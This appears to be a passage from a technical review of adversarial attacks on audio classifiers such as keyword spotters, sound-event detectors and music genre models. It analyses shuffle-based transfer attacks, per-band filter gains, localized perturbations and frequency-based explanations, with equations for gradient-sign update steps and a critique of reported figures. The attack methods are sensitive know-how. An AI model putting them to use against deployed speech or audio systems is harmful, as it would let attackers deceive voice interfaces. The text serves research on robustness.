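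The researchers found many linear pieces between the original and adversarial pictures, whereas the strictest version of the linear explanation would put both on the same piece. In one comparison of normally trained networks, the line to the adversarial picture crossed a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of distance as a line in a random direction. The gradient at the original picture was also a poor guide to how the network behaved along the line to the adversarial picture, with an average error of more than 250 per cent when compared with the gradients further along.

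This rules out the strict version, but the sign step can work without it, because the changes only have to push the score in the right direction on balance. If a third of the 3,920 equally weighted cells pushed the score the wrong way, the lead would still fall by 1.31 instead of 3.92. The attacker would need a larger budget or have to recompute the gradient between steps. That fits Hwang's attacks on a keyword spotter, in which many steps did far more damage than one at the same SNR. The weighted sum explains how small changes can accumulate, but it doesn't predict how far they will move a real network's score.

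Sotoudeh and Thakur found up to five times fewer linear pieces in networks trained to resist attacks. This is compatible with linearity causing the vulnerability, because a linear function is easy to attack only if its weights are large enough. With an average weight of 0.001, the same change of 0.1 per cell would move the lead by only 0.39. A robust network can therefore be more linear than an ordinary one and still respond less to every cell. Sotoudeh and Thakur's measurements come from images, and the logarithm in a keyword spotter's front end adds further nonlinearity when the attacker changes the audio samples.

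### How a network collects evidence from the whole clip

The design of a keyword spotter also makes it possible to spread a perturbation over time. Because a convolutional network slides the same filters over the whole clip, one that responds to the hiss of an "s" does so wherever the hiss occurs. Many networks then average each filter's responses over the clip, a step called average pooling. If $h_k[t]$ is the response of filter $k$ at frame $t$, the logit for word $c$ is

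$$z_c = \sum_k a_{c,k}\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_k[t],$$

where $a_{c,k}$ is the weight of that filter for the word. To raise the average response of a filter by 0.5 over 98 frames, an attacker can raise it by 0.5 in every frame or by 49 in a single one. Small changes in the pauses count as much as equally effective changes during the word.

Other designs are vulnerable to different perturbations. Max pooling keeps only each filter's strongest response, so an attacker can add evidence for a wrong word by changing the input in one place. Suppressing the right word is harder, because the attacker has to weaken all the strong responses of its filter. A keyword transformer computes averages with weights that depend on the input, so the attacker can also change how much each frame contributes.

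If a network only averaged local evidence, the order of the sounds would not affect its output beyond the length of its filters. An experimenter can test this by cutting up a recording and rearranging the pieces.

### Time Shuffle

Deng and colleagues did this in *Time Shuffle* with 350 clips and three keyword spotters trained on the 35 words of Speech Commands. In one version, they cut each clip into three or five pieces and shuffled them. In the other, they kept the speech sounds, or phonemes, in order but shuffled short parts within each one.

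| Input | BC-ResNet | Wav2KWS | Keyword transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original clips | 95.5% | 86.3% | 99.7% |
| Three pieces, shuffled | 88% | 81% | 98% |
| Five pieces, shuffled | 72% | 73% | 98% |
| Three parts within each phoneme, shuffled | 72% | 71% | 94% |
| Five parts within each phoneme, shuffled | 59% | 62% | 89% |

With three shuffled pieces, the networks kept 92, 94 and 98 per cent of their original accuracy. (Two of the relative figures printed for Wav2KWS, 76 and 85 per cent, do not match the accuracies beside them, which give 85 per cent for five pieces and 82 per cent for three parts within each phoneme.) The researchers conclude that the networks rely mainly on short local patterns, and that different parts of a recording can each support the right answer.

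The first conclusion has better support than the second, but cutting a clip into thirds is a mild test. If a "yes" lasts half a second in the middle of the clip, two thirds of it falls in the middle piece and stays intact when the pieces are shuffled. One random order in six also leaves all three pieces where they were. With five pieces, the longest intact stretch of the same word is 0.2 seconds. BC-ResNet then loses about a quarter of its accuracy, which shows that order matters to it, while the keyword transformer is barely affected.

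To show that the evidence is redundant, an experimenter would have to delete some of it and check whether the network's answer stays the same. Shuffling can't show this because it keeps all the local patterns except those at the cuts, so a network that needed every one of them could still find them.

Deng and colleagues support the claim with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each part of an input contributes to the output by comparing results with and without that part. For a recording of "bird", most of the contribution came from the "br" and the vowel. After shuffling, it came from the vowel and the final "d", and the network still gave "bird" a probability of 97 per cent. This suggests that BC-ResNet can use different evidence for the same word. But they show only one keyword-spotting recording, and some of the change in the SHAP map is unavoidable because shuffling moves the sounds.

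#### Shuffling during the attack

The researchers used the same idea to build perturbations that transfer to other networks. Under the linear explanation, if two networks learn similar weights for the same task, a direction that raises the loss of one will often raise the loss of the other, which would explain the transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues found some evidence for this in digit classification. When adversarial examples built on a deep network also fooled a shallow linear classifier, the two gave the same wrong answer 84.6 per cent of the time.

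A perturbation may also exploit details of the particular recording and network that it was built on, and these do not transfer. To discourage this, Deng and colleagues add up gradients from the original order and from several shuffled versions at each step:

$$g = \nabla_\delta L(x+\delta,\,y) + w\sum_{m=1}^{M}\nabla_\delta L\big(\tau_m(x+\delta),\,y\big).$$

The function $\tau_m$ shuffles the altered recording. The attack used three shuffles with a weight $w$ of one third, then moved every sample by 0.001 in the direction of the sign of $g$, for 30 steps. Shuffling tends to reduce support for changes that work only in combination with a distant part of the recording, while changes that disturb a short stretch of sound wherever it occurs keep their support.

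All perturbations were built on BC-ResNet and tested on the other two networks. The corrected columns leave out clips that the networks misclassified without any attack, again assuming these stay misclassified under attack. For example, 56.1 per cent on Wav2KWS becomes (0.561 − 0.137) / 0.863, or 49.1 per cent. STA-MDCT is an earlier attack that transforms the recording's spectrum while building the perturbation.

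| Attack built on BC-ResNet | Wav2KWS | Corrected | Transformer | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 43.0% | 34.0% | 50.3% | 50.2% |
| STA-MDCT | 53.7% | 46.3% | 48.5% | 48.3% |
| Shuffling three pieces | 52.0% | 44.4% | 56.6% | 56.5% |
| Shuffling within phonemes | 56.1% | 49.1% | 58.6% | 58.5% |

Shuffling within phonemes scores 15 percentage points higher than the basic method on Wav2KWS and 8 points higher on the transformer after correction. It beats STA-MDCT on Wav2KWS by only about 8 of the 350 clips, which could be chance. Deng and colleagues also added shuffling to six existing attacks, including the basic method. Average transfer success on the two keyword spotters rose from about 47 to 50 per cent, but STA-MDCT did worse on both.

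Giving each shuffled version as much weight as the original order lowered average transfer success on keywords by 11.5 points. A perturbation evidently still has to fit the order in which the victim's network receives the sounds.

The attacks could change each sample by up to 0.03, or 983 units in a 16-bit recording. That is more than the 800 units Du and colleagues allowed and almost four times the 255 in the genetic search. In a clip with a power of 0.01, a perturbation that reached the limit everywhere would have an SNR of only about 10 dB. The results tables include no SNR and no figures for random noise of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the transfer came from loudness. The experiment shows that evidence for a word is largely local, so an attacker can work on many parts of the clip at once, but it did not measure how evenly the successful perturbations were spread.

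### One gain for each frequency band

The filter attack by Dettmer and colleagues multiplies each mel band by one gain, which is constant over the whole recording. The attacker can choose 128 numbers for PaSST, a spectrogram transformer, and 64 for CNN14, a convolutional network, while an attacker who could edit the spectrogram freely could choose thousands. Because the gains don't vary over time, they cannot change only the vowel of "yes" or the pause before it.

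All gains start at 1, which leaves the sound unchanged. If $S$ is the current altered spectrogram and $h_b$ the gain of band $b$, each step applies

$$h_b \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon]}\left(h_b + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\partial L}{\partial S[t,b]}\right).$$

The program adds up each band's gradients over time and raises that band's gain if the sum is positive. For example, if a band's gradients over three frames are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2, the sum is 0.4, so the gain rises by the step size $\alpha$, to at most $1+\varepsilon$.

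The printed rule omits a factor from the gradient with respect to the gain. By the chain rule, each term should be multiplied by the cell's original value, because a gain changes a large cell more than a small one. If the three cells hold 1, 5 and 0.5, the correct sum is 0.3 − 0.5 + 0.1 = −0.1, so raising the gain would lower the loss. The rule can therefore step in the wrong direction, and a search with the full derivative might find more harmful filters.

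The gradient search still beat random search by a significant margin on Speech Commands and in every comparison on two other datasets except CNN14 on recordings of musical instruments. The researchers used a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test at the 5 per cent level, which checks whether one method wins consistently across pairs of results. If the pairs were the five trained copies of a network, the gradient search had to win on all five to reach that level.

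The weighted sum helps to explain why such a restricted attack can work. In the running example of 98 frames and 40 bands, an attacker could add a constant to each band instead of multiplying it. A change of 0.1 still moves the score by the full 3.92 if all weights within each band have the same sign. If the signs vary randomly over time, most of the effect cancels and the score moves by only about 0.3. The attack's success therefore suggests that the networks respond to some bands in much the same way throughout a clip, although a large perturbation budget could offset much of the cancellation.

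A real microphone or room multiplies the energy in a band, which adds a constant to each of the band's log-mel cells. Multiplying the cells after the logarithm would be a different change. The paper describes the input only as a mel spectrogram, without specifying whether it is logarithmic. The researchers published sound examples and consider the small perturbations in them hard to notice, but they did not run a listening test.

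#### Training against the filters

Dettmer and colleagues then trained PaSST on filtered spectrograms, with one network for each training budget from 0.1 to 1.0. Training with even a small budget made the networks much more accurate under the filter attack on all three datasets. Their accuracy declined when the attack used a larger budget than the training had. Networks trained with larger budgets also lost some accuracy on unaltered recordings. On Speech Commands and the musical instruments, training took up to ten times as long.

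The test used the same attack as training, including its imprecise update rule. The result shows that a network can learn to tolerate constant gains, but not that it resists changes that vary over time. An attacker who can edit every spectrogram cell can perturb the input in far more directions, and the networks may have learned to ignore only a few of them.

### Attacks confined to part of the recording

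An attacker may also succeed while leaving most of the spectrogram unchanged, but the changes to the rest must be larger. In the weighted-sum example, if all 3,920 weights equal 0.01 and the attacker can change only a quarter of the cells, each change has to grow from 0.1 to 0.4 to move the score by 3.92. The L2 norm of the perturbation doubles from 6.26 to 12.5.

With the uneven weights from the earlier example, restricting the attack to the 20 influential cells increases the required L2 norm much less. Each cell has to change by 0.49, which gives a norm of 2.19, hardly more than the 2.11 needed when the attacker can change the whole grid. But the largest single change is almost five times that of the evenly spread perturbation. An attacker can therefore leave most cells alone with little increase in the L2 norm if the evidence is concentrated and the budget allows large local changes.

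#### A limited stretch of time

Su, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage Fools the Ear, Mute Hides the Truth*, measured this cost in sound-event detection. Such systems report which sounds occur at each moment, for example a door opening while a dog barks. The attacker wanted to insert or delete one event during a three-second stretch and leave the rest of the output alone. The researchers perturbed only that stretch and minimised

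$$\ell = \ell_{\mathrm{target}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\mathrm{rest}},$$

where the first term measures how far the output in the target stretch is from the attacker's goal, and the second penalises changes to all other outputs. They compared their attack with Carlini and Wagner's method applied to the whole clip and with FAAG, an earlier attack on a limited stretch. Success is the share of target frames that changed as intended, and unintended edits are the share of other outputs that changed.

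| Network | Attack | Perturbed part | Success | Unintended edits | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRNN, a recurrent network | Carlini and Wagner | whole clip | 91.30% | 12.23% | 12.96 dB |
| CRNN | FAAG | target stretch | 76.65% | 2.13% | 19.42 dB |
| CRNN | Su and colleagues' attack | target stretch | 81.81% | 5.18% | 20.16 dB |
| ATST-SED, a transformer | Carlini and Wagner | whole clip | 99.11% | 3.57% | 9.32 dB |
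| ATST-SED | FAAG | target stretch | 50.86% | 0.52% | 13.55 dB |
| ATST-SED | Su and colleagues' attack | target stretch | 91.77% | 0.67% | 13.55 dB |

Limiting the perturbation to the target stretch lowered the success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points compared with the whole-clip attack. The large gap between the two local attacks on ATST-SED shows that the search method can affect success more than the restriction does.

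The SNR averages over the whole clip, so the higher SNRs do not mean that the local perturbations were quieter while they lasted. At the same loudness, a perturbation that fills 3 seconds of a 10-second clip has an SNR 5.2 dB higher than one that fills the whole clip. In a 25-second clip, the difference is 9.2 dB. Each dataset in the experiment had clips of one of these lengths, and the observed gains were 7.2 and 4.2 dB. Within the target stretch, the local perturbation was probably about as loud as the one that covered the whole clip.

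#### Selected regions of a piece of music

*MAIA* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attacks music classifiers by changing only selected parts of the spectrogram, and this restriction seemed to have no drawback. The attacker uses Grad-CAM, which combines a network's internal activations with the gradients of the winning class, to find the parts that most support the classifier's answer. A second network, trained to fill gaps in music, then rebuilds these parts. After each small change made to fool the classifier, this network rebuilds them again so that they still fit the surrounding music.

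On the GTZAN music collection, this attack reportedly succeeded in 93.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 84.6 per cent for projected gradient descent and 89.1 per cent for Carlini and Wagner's method. Listeners rated its altered audio 3.8 out of 5 for similarity to the original, compared with 3.2 and 3.3 for the other two. A version without access to the network's parameters finds the important parts of the audio by silencing half-second pieces one at a time. It succeeded in 77.9 per cent of attempts with at most 1,000 queries.

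These success rates are hard to reconcile with the rest of the results. If the classifier had misclassified 93.5 per cent of the test recordings, its accuracy would be 6.5 per cent, but Liu and colleagues report 46.6 per cent, down from 82.8 per cent without an attack. They also do not state how much of each recording they rebuilt. Attacks by projected gradient descent and by Carlini and Wagner's method usually run for more than the ten steps allowed here, so the comparison may understate how well both work. The three attacks rank in the same order by success rate, remaining accuracy and listeners' ratings, which is some evidence that choosing the right regions helps but does not show how small those regions can be.

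#### A few frequencies

Kelly and Chockler (2026), in *I Guess That's Why They Call it the Blues*, looked for the smallest part of a recording that is enough for a classifier to give it the same label. They computed one Fourier transform of the whole recording, which gives about 240,000 frequencies for a 30-second piece of music. Their program, FreqReX, needs no access to the network's parameters. It splits the frequencies into groups, queries the classifier with different combinations and ranks the frequencies by how much they contribute to the label. It then adds them back in that order until the classifier gives the original label again. The resulting set may not be the smallest one that is enough.

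For five music classifiers on GTZAN, the average sufficient set ranged from 0.11 per cent of the frequencies, for hip-hop with one network, to 41 per cent, for disco with another. It was at most 2.2 per cent for classical music across all five networks, and between 10.5 and 40 per cent for rock. The evidence is therefore much more concentrated for some classes and networks than for others.

The program continues until it finds a set of frequencies whose removal also changes the label. In a blues recording that Kelly and Chockler show in detail, this set is larger than the sufficient one. Removing only the sufficient frequencies left the label unchanged, so the remaining frequencies could support it too. The shuffling experiment lacked this kind of deletion test, which shows redundant evidence at least for this recording.

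The researchers then changed the strength of up to 1,000 of the most important frequencies, one after another. This changed the label of 48 to 82 per cent of correctly classified music recordings, depending on the network. Their headline figure, that a single frequency was enough 58 per cent of the time, comes from the most susceptible music classifier and seems to count only successful attacks. Among all correctly classified recordings, one frequency was enough for about 46 per cent with that classifier and about 9 per cent with the most resistant one.

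A single frequency in this transform is a steady tone lasting the whole 30 seconds, so the perturbation is as concentrated as possible in frequency but affects every frame of a spectrogram. Kelly and Chockler also made a version that changes the important frequencies frame by frame, starting where they are strongest, until the label changes. It worked on nearly all the recordings whose labels the first version had changed. In one example, a brief, very faint spike about 1.6 seconds into a sung recording changed its label from "calm" to "sad".

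Many of these changes are so small that they disappear when a program rounds the samples to save them as an ordinary audio file. An attacker would have to pass the unrounded samples directly to the classifier, so such changes pose no threat to a device with a microphone. They do show that a network's output can depend on very little of the sound.

Together with the attacks on sound-event detectors, this makes it unlikely that a perturbation has to be spread out to work. But none of these three studies attacked a keyword spotter, and how much harder an attack becomes when it is restricted may differ between one short word and half a minute of music. To measure this, researchers could attack the same Speech Commands clips with changes allowed throughout the clip, only during the word, or only in the pauses. They would have to compare the smallest successful perturbations by their loudness within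 the altered part, since averaging over the whole clip would make shorter perturbations seem quieter.
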